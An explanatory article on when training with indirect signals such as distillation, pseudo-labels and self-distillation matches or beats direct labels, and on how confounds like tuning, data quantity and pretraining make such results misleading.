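# When indirect training signals beat direct labels, and how such results can mislead

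## Gold labels, indirect signals and what a fair comparison needs

The usual way to train a machine-learning model is to give it examples with the right answer attached to each. A direct label is an answer that a person or a trusted source gave for the training example itself. An indirect signal is any training target or reward that comes from somewhere else, such as another model's output, the model's own earlier answers after filtering, or a vote among several of its attempts.

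Indirect signals are cheap and often work less well than direct labels. But in several well-known experiments in speech recognition, Go and school mathematics, models trained on indirect signals did as well as models trained on direct labels, or better. Researchers care about this partly because labels cost money. A longer-term reason is that people may be unable to supply good labels at all once models surpass them at a task, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The results are easy to misread, because their meaning depends on which labels the indirect signal beat and on what else differed between the two models.

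### How the training works

In supervised training, a model receives an input, such as a photograph, and produces an output, such as the name of a dog breed. The training algorithm compares the output with the label and adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside the network) to reduce the error. This process, repeated over many examples, is most of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as deep learning.

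Large models are trained in stages. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, so the targets come from the text itself. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task.

A teacher is the model or procedure that produces an indirect signal, and the student is the model that trains on it. The student can be smaller or larger than the teacher, and can be a later version of it. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabelled example and that a student then trains on.

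In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts without a target output to copy, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Sometimes a program can compute the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests for code and exact-match checks as examples, and contrasts them with preference tuning, where the judge is a learned model. The program's reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, whatever steps led there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that successes may be rare, so the model has to search a large space before it receives any reward, and that the check usually captures only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

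The literature calls such rewards "verifiable", but the term covers two different things. *CPMobius* (2026) defines the reward as 1 when the model's answer matches the known answer or, if there isn't one, the most common answer among the model's own attempts. Only the known answer is an outside check, meaning a source of correctness that depends on neither the learner nor its teacher. If a model makes the same mistake in nine of sixteen attempts, a majority vote rewards the wrong answer and gives nothing to the correct attempts.

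### What "gold" can mean

Experimenters call whatever label they treat as correct "gold", and they often use the student's performance after training on gold labels as a ceiling. Depending on the experiment, the gold label may be the truth, an expert's answer, one crowd worker's answer or the answer key of a benchmark. Showing that an indirect signal beats one of these doesn't show that it would beat the others.

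The truth is the simplest case. The rules of Go settle who won a finished game, and no annotator's opinion comes into it.

Expert judgments can be too inconsistent to serve as gold labels. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding mistakes in image collections, includes 400 images on which medical experts judged whether the existing label was wrong. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance; the usual cutoff for reliable labels is 0.667. With agreement that low, a student model that "beats the expert" may only have matched the opinions of other experts.

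Crowd labels are weaker still, and Wen and colleagues distinguish them from gold labels. One of their tasks, based on the Alpaca dataset, asks which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The human training labels for this task come from one person per example, while the test labels come from a vote of four. Their label-free method scored 68.0% against 65.5% for the human labels, so it beat labels from single annotators. On two other tasks, spotting false answers to trivia questions and checking school mathematics, the method scored about a percentage point below gold labels (90.9% against 92.0%, and 77.0% against 78.1%). Even the gold labels in the mathematics task relied partly on another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked the intermediate steps against the reference solutions.

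*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that benchmark answer keys tend to stay unchanged after release, and that later benchmarks copy them, including their mistakes. An answer in such a key may have started as one annotator's guess several datasets earlier.

Some questions may have no single truth for these labels to approximate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks with one shared truth from tasks where the right label can reasonably differ from person to person, such as judging hate speech or sentiment. On the second kind of task, "more accurate than human labels" means something like "closer to the majority", which is a real but more modest property.

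### Three claims in one word

"The student outperformed" can mean that the student beat its teacher, that it beat the same model trained on direct labels for the same examples, or that it won because indirect labels cost less, which let it train on more data. People often confuse these claims, but any of them can be true when the others are false.

In *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label*, Hwang, Sim and colleagues (2022) trained a small speech recognition model on human transcripts, and it got 5.9% of words wrong on voice searches. The same model trained on transcripts from a teacher model about four times its size got 5.1% wrong, still more than the teacher's own 4.1%.

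In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained student language models of many sizes on the predictions of teacher language models, and some students predicted text better than their teachers. Yet the study concludes that this kind of training cannot beat ordinary supervised training once both have enough data or computation. Below a threshold of data or computation that grows with the size of the student, learning from a teacher is more efficient, provided that the teacher already exists or has other uses. If the teacher would have to be trained for only one student, supervised training is the better choice.

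The standard experiment in semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, mostly measures the benefit of cheap labels and more data. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) kept 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and treated another 41,000 photographs as unlabelled. Pseudo-labelling cut the error rate from 20.26% to 17.78%, which is useful to anyone with 4,000 labels and no budget for more. But the model trained with pseudo-labels used eleven times as many photographs as the model trained on direct labels alone, so the result doesn't show whether a pseudo-label is any better than a direct label for the same photograph.

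### Random and systematic error

Direct labels contain mistakes and so do indirect ones, and it is tempting to compare them by counting. The count leaves out something important.

Suppose two label sets cover the same 1,000 photographs of dogs, 100 for each of ten breeds, and each set has 100 wrong labels. In the first, the errors are random, so about 90 of the beagles are labeled "beagle" and the labels of the other ten or so are spread roughly evenly over the other nine breeds. In the second, every beagle is labeled "basset hound" and all the other labels are right.

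Both sets are 90% accurate. The scattered mistakes are random error. They are unrelated to each other, so they tend to cancel in training, and "beagle" remains by far the best guess for a beagle. A student trained on that set could score close to 100% on a correctly labelled test if it doesn't memorise the individual errors. The beagle mistakes are systematic error, which follows a rule that a student can learn. Every beagle in that set is labelled a basset hound, so a student trained on it learns to make the same mistake. On a test with equal numbers of each breed it cannot score above 90%, however many more photographs the same labeller supplies.

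Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, ran something close to this comparison on CIFAR-10. They corrupted labels either by picking a wrong class at random or by always moving to the next class in a fixed order. With half the labels wrong, the model trained on random errors reached 85.35% accuracy, while the model trained on systematic errors reached only 40.72%. The gap is unsurprising because random corruption leaves the true class with half the labels and each of the nine other classes with under 6%, whereas the fixed shift splits the labels evenly between the true class and one wrong class.

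At lower error rates the gap disappears. With 9% of labels wrong, both models were within a fifth of a point of their clean baselines, and with 23% wrong, the systematic errors did slightly less damage. An older experiment in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) suggests why. Networks tolerated structured errors as long as the correct label stayed the most common one by at least a small margin. The overall error rate is therefore the wrong measure, because in the dog example only 10% of all labels are wrong but every beagle is mislabeled.

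Systematic errors sometimes do less harm than random ones. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that networks cope easily with uniformly random errors and suffer more from errors that depend on what is in the image. But *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) compared images labelled by search keyword with clean images whose labels had been flipped at random to about the same error rate, and the naturally occurring mistakes hurt less. Many of the badly labelled images seem to have shown none of the classes (a search for "Tomcat" returned few cats), and such images probably do little to make a network confuse two real classes. Wen and colleagues report a similar result with language models. A model learned better from labels it had chosen than from gold labels with random mistakes added until the two sets were equally accurate.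 They suspect that the chosen labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task.

Human labels mix both kinds of error, and Chew and colleagues offer a way to pull them apart. In their model the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

where μ is the true value, β is error from the item itself (an ambiguous sentence, a blurred image), ρ is the annotator's standing tendency and σ is a slip of the moment. Someone without medical training may reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time; that is ρ. Someone tired may get a question about Venus right on one occasion and wrong on the next; that is σ. Taking a vote among many annotators reduces σ, and it reduces ρ too if their biases differ. It does nothing about β when an item misleads nearly everybody. Votes among a model's own attempts have the same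 limitation, and worse, since every attempt comes from one "annotator".

### What to hold fixed

To show that training on indirect labels works better than training on direct ones, an experiment should change only the labels. This requires attention to five things.

1. The starting model. Oliver and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger labelled collection, and fine-tuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels with no unlabelled data. Its error rate of 12.09% beat the best of their semi-supervised methods, at 13.13%. A student with a better start can win on any labels.
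2. The inputs. Both students should see the same examples. Filtering breaks this rule quietly, because a teacher that drops the examples it is unsure of has changed the inputs as well as the labels. Hwang and colleagues report that only the labels differed between their two students, but their method includes a confidence filter, so the recordings may not have matched exactly.
3. The amount of data, and with it the computation. The teacher's own training belongs on the bill unless the teacher was there anyway.
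4. Tuning effort, meaning the number of settings that the experimenters tried for each model before reporting the best.
5. The source of the test labels. It should be independent of both sets of training labels, since errors in the test can favour whichever student makes the same ones.

Of these, tuning is the best-documented source of false gains. One early paper on semi-supervised learning reported that its method cut the CIFAR-10 error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. Oliver and colleagues rebuilt the method, gave it and the plain supervised baseline 1,000 tuning trials each, and got an improvement from 20.26% to 16.37%, which reduced the gain from about 22 points to about four. They used a different network, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but most of the shrinkage came from the baseline, which performed far better after this tuning than it had in the earlier paper.

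*SemiScope* (Shu, Xia and He, 2026) shows that the problem persists. It studied classifiers for security threats such as malware and phishing, with labels for only a tenth of the training data. It compared a system that tuned every part of the process, including how it produced pseudo-labels, with a control that kept the default pseudo-labelling settings and used the same 100 trials to tune only the final classifier. The control recovered a median of 86% of the full system's gain over an untuned one, and the two were statistically equivalent on four of five datasets. Both used pseudo-labels, so the study doesn't test indirect labels against direct ones, but it shows how easily a gain can be credited to the novel part of a system when most of it comes from ordinary tuning of the classifier.

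### Supervision from an earlier stage

The winning student has usually had plenty of human help, which even a careful comparison can obscure. Hwang and colleagues' student did better when trained on machine transcripts than on human ones, but the teacher that produced those transcripts had first learned from about 575,000 hours of transcribed speech. People had transcribed roughly 133,000 of those hours, and most of the rest came with filtered YouTube transcripts. Another 1.15 million hours had no labels. The researchers say that a good first teacher still needs human labels.

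Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that computer vision methods trained without labels generally still depend on human judgement. Photographers put the interesting object in the middle of the frame, and dataset builders decide which photographs to keep. Human judgement also shapes the training objective. Many label-free methods teach a network to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same thing, which is sensible for dogs but wrong for road signs. Lao also read 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from a leading vision conference between 2020 and 2025, and found that a growing share relied on an outside pretrained model. Lao recommends that authors disclose which pretrained models they used, how the data were selected, and whether anyone tuned the pretraining on the evaluation data.

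With language models, the earlier stage is pretraining on text that people wrote. That text contains worked solutions, corrected misconceptions and many arguments about which answers are better, and it may contain some of the test questions. When a student improves without labels, the reason may therefore be elicitation, which is training that brings out an ability the pretrained model already has. Wen and colleagues describe their own method this way. They think their models had already learned the concepts of truth and helpfulness from the text, and that the method did not teach them much more about either.

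## Distillation: learning from another model's probabilities

In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible answer, instead of from one correct answer per example. Engineers first used the method to make models that need less computation to run. They trained a large network, or several networks whose predictions they averaged, and then trained a small network to imitate the result. The small network usually did a little worse than its teacher but better than an identical network trained on direct labels. In some later experiments, the student outperformed its teacher.

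### The teacher's probabilities and the loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. A network that sorts images into classes first computes a score for each class, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score for class *i*, the sum runs over all classes, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher's scores for a photograph of a beagle are 6 for "beagle", 3 for "basset hound" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%.

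A direct label would put 100% on "beagle". The teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels, also show that this beagle looks a bit like a basset hound and hardly at all like a truck. But the probabilities for the other classes are very small, so they barely affect training. Raising the temperature to 3 changes the probabilities to 66.5% for beagle, 24.5% for basset hound and 9.0% for truck, so the resemblance affects training more.

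The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets:

L(teacher) = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. This quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the examples also have direct labels, the experimenter can add a second cross-entropy between the student's output and the label, this time at a temperature of 1:

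loss = (1 − α) · T² · L(teacher) + α · L(label)

The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the teacher's contribution to the student's gradient by roughly that amount. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small α, so that most of the signal came from the teacher. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test. A smaller network made 146 errors when it trained on the labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the large network had trained with several techniques that discourage memorisation and the small network that made 146 errors had trained with none of them. In a more surprising experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the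 student's training images. After they adjusted one number, the student's built-in preference for answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment using the test itself, but the student could hardly have learned the shape of a 3 from anything except the soft labels on other digits, such as a 2 that looked slightly like a 3.

Hinton and colleagues also ran a speech experiment in which a network had to identify the sound in each short slice of a recording. Trained on labels for all the data, the network got 58.9% of slices right. With only 3% of the data, it got 44.5% when trained on labels and 57.0% when trained on soft labels. Both of the 3% networks trained on the same recordings, but the teacher that produced the soft labels had trained on the full set. The soft labels carried information from the other 97% of the recordings, so the result is better evidence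 of how compactly a teacher can pass on what it learned than of how many labels the whole process needs.

### Students that beat a teacher of their own size

Compression can't be the whole explanation if the student is as large as the teacher. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network on labels, then trained a second network of the same design, with new random starting weights, on the first one's probabilities. The first network is both the teacher and the model trained on direct labels, so a student that beats it beats both. The error rates below are for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the numbers in each network's name roughly describe its depth and width.

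| Network | Labels only (the teacher) | Teacher's probabilities only | Both | Probabilities with wrong classes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.68% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.93% | 17.43% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.50% | 16.84% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.41% | 16.34% |

The students trained only on the teacher's probabilities did best in all four rows, and adding the direct labels back made them worse. The gains were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Chance accounts for some of that, since two students of the first network with different random starting weights had error rates of 16.95% and 17.61%.

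The pattern was weaker on the easier CIFAR-10, where five of eight networks improved and three got slightly worse, including the two largest DenseNets. It was also weaker for language models trained on newspaper text, which improved only when the researchers combined the teacher's probabilities with the real next words.

Furlanello and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Their image teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on their training photographs, so the teacher's top answer was the direct label. A student trained "without labels" on the same photographs therefore still received every label, in a softened form. The language-model teachers were far from fitting their training text perfectly, so their students lost information without the labels.

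The last column of the table shows a test of whether students learn from the resemblances between classes. The researchers kept the teacher's top probability in place and shuffled the others, so that "basset hound" might get the probability the teacher gave to "truck". The students still beat their teachers, but by less, and on three of the four networks most of the gain disappeared. In another test, the student trained on ordinary labels and gave more weight to the examples on which the teacher was confident. That helped a little on two networks, made no difference on the third and made the largest one worse. So the resemblances seem to matter, but softening the labels helps somewhat even without them.

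Other students had weaker teachers of a different design. DenseNet-90-60 had an error rate of 17.69% when trained on labels. With a teacher at 30.05% error, it reached 24.93%, much better than the teacher but much worse than with labels. With a teacher at 20.88% error, it reached 17.52%, marginally better than with labels. The students easily beat their teachers, but they needed a reasonably good teacher to beat training on labels.

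### Why a probability can be a better target than a label

*Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) offers a statistical explanation. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the dog in it could be a beagle or a basset hound, and 70% of dogs that look like this are beagles. The ideal target for a student is then 0.7 for "beagle". A direct label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it is right on average, but its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A teacher that always outputs 0.75 is biased by 0.05, but its squared error is only 0.0025, so it gives a far better target for this photograph than the label does.

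The student will see other photographs like it, however, and the randomness in the labels averages out. Over *n* similar photographs with independent labels, the average label has an expected squared error of 0.21/*n*. The teacher's error stays at 0.0025 because it makes the same mistake each time. The two are equal when

0.21/*n* = 0.0025, so *n* = 84

The teacher's target is better than the labels only when there are fewer than 84 examples. A teacher with twice the bias would lose its advantage at 21. If the photograph were clear enough for the true probability to be 0.99, the labels would hardly vary, and a teacher with a bias of 0.05 would be worse than the labels after about four examples. So a teacher helps most when the right answer is uncertain and there are few examples.

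Menon and colleagues prove a general version. For any fixed student, let R be its average loss over all possible data and R̃ the loss measured on *N* examples with the teacher's probabilities as targets. Then

E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ V/*N* + C · D²

where V is the variance of the measured loss from one example to another, D is the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and C is a constant. More examples shrink the first term and leave the second alone. If the teacher gave the true probabilities, D would be zero, and R̃ would never be a noisier estimate of R than the loss computed from sampled labels. The reason is that the variance of the ordinary loss has two parts, one from which examples happen to be in the training set and one from which label each example happened to get. True probabilities remove the second part.

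On this account, a good teacher gives accurate probabilities, which is different from getting a high score. The researchers trained teachers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into the same small student. Deeper teachers classified more photographs correctly, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse by a measure that penalises confident mistakes, and their students became less accurate. In a separate experiment on artificial data, the researchers distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing its top answers, and the benefit of distillation shrank as the distortion grew.

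The theory assumes that teacher and student learn from separate examples, so it doesn't directly cover born-again networks, which reuse the teacher's training set. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) adds that a less noisy loss does not by itself explain higher accuracy.

An experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, suggests how the noise could reach a student's answers. They labelled CIFAR-10 photographs "animal" or "object", deliberately mislabelled 30% of the cats as objects, and trained a network until it fitted every label. The network then called roughly 30% of new cats objects. Networks trained this way tend to reproduce the randomness in their labels rather than predict the majority label. A soft target that gives each cat a 0.7 probability of "animal" contains no individual errors for the network to memorise.

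### When a teacher's mistakes cost nothing

Nakkiran and Bansal also tested hard pseudo-labels, which keep only the teacher's top answer, not its probabilities. They trained a teacher on 5,000 or 10,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, had it label new ones, and trained a student of the same design on *k* of those. For comparison, they trained the same network on *k* photographs with true labels. One would expect training on true labels to give higher accuracy, because the teacher in the case they describe is right only about 80% of the time.

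The teacher's labels and the true labels gave nearly the same test error as long as the student saw at most half as many examples as the teacher had. When the student saw far more than that, the true labels gave lower error. Across teachers and students trained on 1,000 to 25,000 examples, the student's error seemed to depend only on the smaller of the two training set sizes.

The teacher's mistakes follow systematically from what it learned, but a student with few examples can't learn the rule behind them. In Nakkiran and Bansal's terms, a network of the same type could not learn to distinguish the teacher's labels from true ones with so few examples. With more examples, the student can learn the rule and begins to copy it.

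Indirect and direct labels performed equally well here, but training the teacher took at least twice as many direct labels as the student replaced. Anyone who already has those labels could train on them instead. The result is more useful as a warning that a small test, with a few thousand pseudo-labels, could show no harm from a teacher whose mistakes would do a lot of damage at full scale.

### Students that don't copy, and gains that hide losses

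A student can become less accurate as it copies its teacher more closely, which suggests that distillation doesn't work only by passing on what the teacher knows. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often student and teacher gave the same top answer. On CIFAR-100, a student and teacher of identical design agreed on less than 80% of the test images. The student was more accurate than the teacher, but adding computer-generated images to its training set raised the agreement and lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's.

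A perfect copy would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, so a student of the same size can beat its teacher only by failing to copy it perfectly. Stanton and colleagues attribute this failure mostly to optimisation. In a simplified experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the student's training examples after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. It reached nearly 100% when the teacher's final weights made up at least 37.5% of the blend used as its starting weights, so a near-perfect copy existed but ordinary training didn't find it.

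Much of the benefit of born-again networks may come from regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. Furlanello and colleagues used little other regularisation, so a better-regularised baseline might have closed some of the gap. Label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes, would have been easy to try. Knowledge transfer seems more important when the teacher is much better than the student could be alone. Stanton and colleagues used three averaged networks as the teacher and found that students that matched the teacher more closely were slightly more accurate, although the closest match was not always the best student.

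A student that does copy its teacher can copy the wrong things. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled a network into another of the same design on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Compared with training on labels, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.42 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.60 points. With the usual 50 test photographs per class, that drop amounts to only about 13 photographs, but the ten worst classes lost accuracy in all six combinations of teacher and student that the researchers tried, by up to 3.80 points.

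Distillation can also lower accuracy for some groups of people. On a census dataset, it raised average accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered accuracy by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women.

Lukasik and colleagues traced the problem to confident mistakes by the teacher. They studied a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had very few examples, and sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student generally did even worse than the teacher. Teacher error also matters in the blurred-dog calculation, where raising the bias from 0.05 to 0.3 makes labels the better target after three examples.

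Distillation doesn't always have this effect. On the ordinary versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the worst class gained more than the average. The worst class also gained on a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes, so rarity alone doesn't predict the harm. Where harm did occur, the researchers could reduce it by giving the teacher less weight on the classes it handled badly. Identifying those classes requires some direct labels.

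### Language models as their own teachers

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and distillation can supply a target for each one. The older approach trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. But when the student writes by itself, it makes mistakes and soon has to continue from text that no good teacher would have produced. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, report that developers have used this successfully to train small models and to merge several specialised models into one.

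The main alternative for mathematics and code is reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. A common version, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at a problem and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Every token in an attempt gets the same score. If all the attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as a severe bottleneck.

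Self-distillation needs no stronger model, because the teacher is the student itself with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution, an error message or an earlier successful attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of this kind called SDPO and reported that it beat reinforcement learning, even on tasks where the only feedback was pass or fail. On those tasks, the model's successful attempts served as hints for the failed ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the reported advantage over GRPO was 7.6%. Both methods got their feedback from the same program, which runs the code against test cases, so the result compares two ways of using direct feedback.

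Adhinarta and colleagues found a flaw in the programming result. The original experiment had used the same problems for training and evaluation, holding back only half of each problem's test cases during training. They repeated it with half the problems set aside, on three models with four runs each. After 200 training steps, GRPO had raised scores on the unseen problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO had lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

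On the training problems, SDPO was ahead at around 80 steps, where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on two of the three models. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each problem, which is consistent with memorisation.

The pattern was similar for science questions. One model trained on chemistry with SDPO reached 77.7% accuracy in that subject, against 68.9% with GRPO. But its average accuracy in the other four subjects fell by 16.6 points with SDPO, while it rose by 1.6 points with GRPO. SDPO lowered average accuracy outside the training subject in four of five cases. The exception was training on tool use, which raised average accuracy in the other subjects by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy in physics by 7.5 points and in tool use itself from 57.9% to 53.5%.

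In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation can reduce mathematical reasoning performance by up to 40%. They give a plausible explanation. A teacher with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to hesitate or backtrack, so its probabilities favour short, confident reasoning. The student learns this style and loses the habit of expressing doubt and changing course, but it won't have the solution when it meets a new problem. On a narrow range of familiar problems, this can look like rapid progress.

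The student's gain from a second method, OPSD, can be wrongly credited to the reference solution that the teacher sees. Adhinarta and colleagues found that removing the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities. A much larger part of the improvement came from running the teacher in the model's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning before an answer, and the student with that mode off. This is elicitation, because training moved a behaviour that the model already had from one mode to the other.

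In theory, self-distillation and reinforcement learning could amount to the same thing. Let π(y) be the model's probability of writing answer y and R(y) the reward. An ideal teacher would raise the probability of rewarded answers and keep everything else in proportion:

π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, imitating this teacher changes the student's weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning. When they measured the actual directions on Qwen3 models, SDPO and OPSD were less aligned than GRPO with the direction that would improve unseen problems, and often pointed away from it. Seeing the solution evidently doesn't turn a model into the ideal teacher.

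These experiments tested self-distillation by itself, on fairly small models (at most 14 billion weights). Other recent methods, such as the one in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026), keep the direct reward and add the teacher's token-by-token signal to it. Adhinarta and colleagues excluded methods that use the teacher only to adjust GRPO's scores from their comparison.

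## Self-training: machine transcripts and machine image labels

In self-training, a teacher model learns from labelled examples and then labels new ones, and a student model trains on these pseudo-labels. The student can become the next teacher, and the process can repeat for as long as accuracy keeps improving. Engineers use self-training mostly to get a better model, often from unlabelled recordings or photographs, whereas they use distillation mostly to get one that needs less compute to run.

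In the speech study where machine transcripts beat human ones, Hwang and colleagues built a strong teacher by repeated self-training and then trained a smaller student on its transcripts.

### How the speech teacher improved on its own labels

The teacher has 600 million weights and processes a whole recording before it produces a transcript. The student has 155 million weights and has to start transcribing while the person is still talking.

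The researchers first trained the teacher on two tasks at once. It learned to transcribe the 575,000 hours of speech that had transcripts, and to predict masked stretches of audio in all the recordings, including 1.15 million hours without transcripts. The teacher got 4.3% of words wrong on voice searches, compared with 4.5% for a model of the same size trained only on the transcribed speech.

The model then transcribed the 575,000 hours again. A separate module estimated how reliable each machine transcript was, and the researchers discarded the doubtful ones. A student of the same size, trained on the rest, reached 4.1%. A second round with that student as the teacher reached 4.0%, and a third round did not improve on that.

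In the second round, the researchers also varied how many hours kept their original labels:

| Hours with original labels | Word error, voice search | Word error, longer speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 330 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| All | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The mixture with 1,000 hours did best, but only by a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. For the smaller student, mixing in 1,000 hours made no difference. Hwang and colleagues still think some human labels may be necessary in practice. They warn that repeated rounds of training on pseudo-labels alone make the labels worse, because each teacher can reinforce the mistakes of the one before. They give no figures for this decline.

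### How much of the gain came from the labels

Training on the teacher's transcripts lowered the small student's word error from 5.9% to 5.1% on voice search and from 3.2% to 2.6% on longer, more conversational speech. In an A/B test with users, the student trained on these transcripts won 30 to 8. The user test is useful because word error only measures differences from a reference transcript, which may contain mistakes.

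The original labels that the pseudo-labels beat included about 440,000 hours of filtered YouTube transcripts, which the study's table lists as "semi" rather than "human". The result therefore doesn't show that a machine transcript beats a careful human one.

The pseudo-label student also had a head start, because the researchers started its training from the 5.9% model, which had already learned from the original labels. This may not have mattered much. When they trained the large model on pseudo-labels from three starting points, with word error rates of 5.3%, 4.5% and 4.3%, it reached 4.1% each time.

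A stronger baseline halves the gap, from 0.8 percentage points to 0.4. The researchers gave the 5.9% model an extra stage of training that directly reduces the expected number of word errors, and its error rate fell to 5.5%. The same stage made the pseudo-label student worse on voice search, raising its error rate from 5.1% to 5.5%, so its best result is still 5.1%.

It also mattered which recordings the teacher transcribed. In the main comparison, the teacher transcribed the recordings whose original transcripts had trained its first version. When the student trained on pseudo-labels for other voice searches, its word error rate was 5.4% or 5.5%. The researchers attribute this to the small model's sensitivity to differences between the sets of recordings. Another possible reason is that a teacher transcribes a recording better if it has already learned from that recording's original transcript.

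Even so, the pseudo-labels were at least as good as the original labels in all these comparisons. Hwang and colleagues say the machine transcripts were more consistent, presumably because a teacher model that learns from many transcribers averages out their mistakes and habits.

A newer study found a similar but smaller advantage for machine transcripts. Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, had three speech recognition systems transcribe 1,410 hours of customer-service calls. A language model that also takes audio as input then resolved the disagreements. A student trained on the corrected transcripts got 8.7% of words wrong on banking calls, against 9.0% for the same model trained on human transcripts. Its error rate was also 0.2 or 0.3 points lower on insurance, retail and telecoms calls. A student trained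 on transcripts that combined the three systems' outputs by simple agreement rules did worse than the one trained on human transcripts, with 10.3% of words wrong on banking calls.

The correcting model had learned from 289 hours of similar calls with human transcripts. Adding those hours to the baselines' training data lowered word error by 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the researchers concluded that the extra data was not the main source of the gains. Their conclusion is convincing for the improvement of more than a point over simple agreement, but less so for the lead over human transcripts, which was hardly bigger than the effect of the extra data.

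### Noisy Student: pseudo-labels on top of true ones

The best-known result of this kind for images comes from *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019). Its network reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 85.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet's own labels.

Their method starts with a teacher trained on the labelled photographs. The teacher labels a much larger collection, and a student at least as large as the teacher trains on both sets at once:

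loss = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + (1/*m*) Σ ℓ(ỹ, f(x̃))

The first sum runs over *n* labelled photographs x with true labels y, and the second over *m* unlabelled photographs x̃ with pseudo-labels ỹ. Here f is the student's output and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The student then becomes the teacher and the process repeats. Over three rounds, the student's accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.1% to 88.4%, although the last round also used more unlabelled photographs in each training step.

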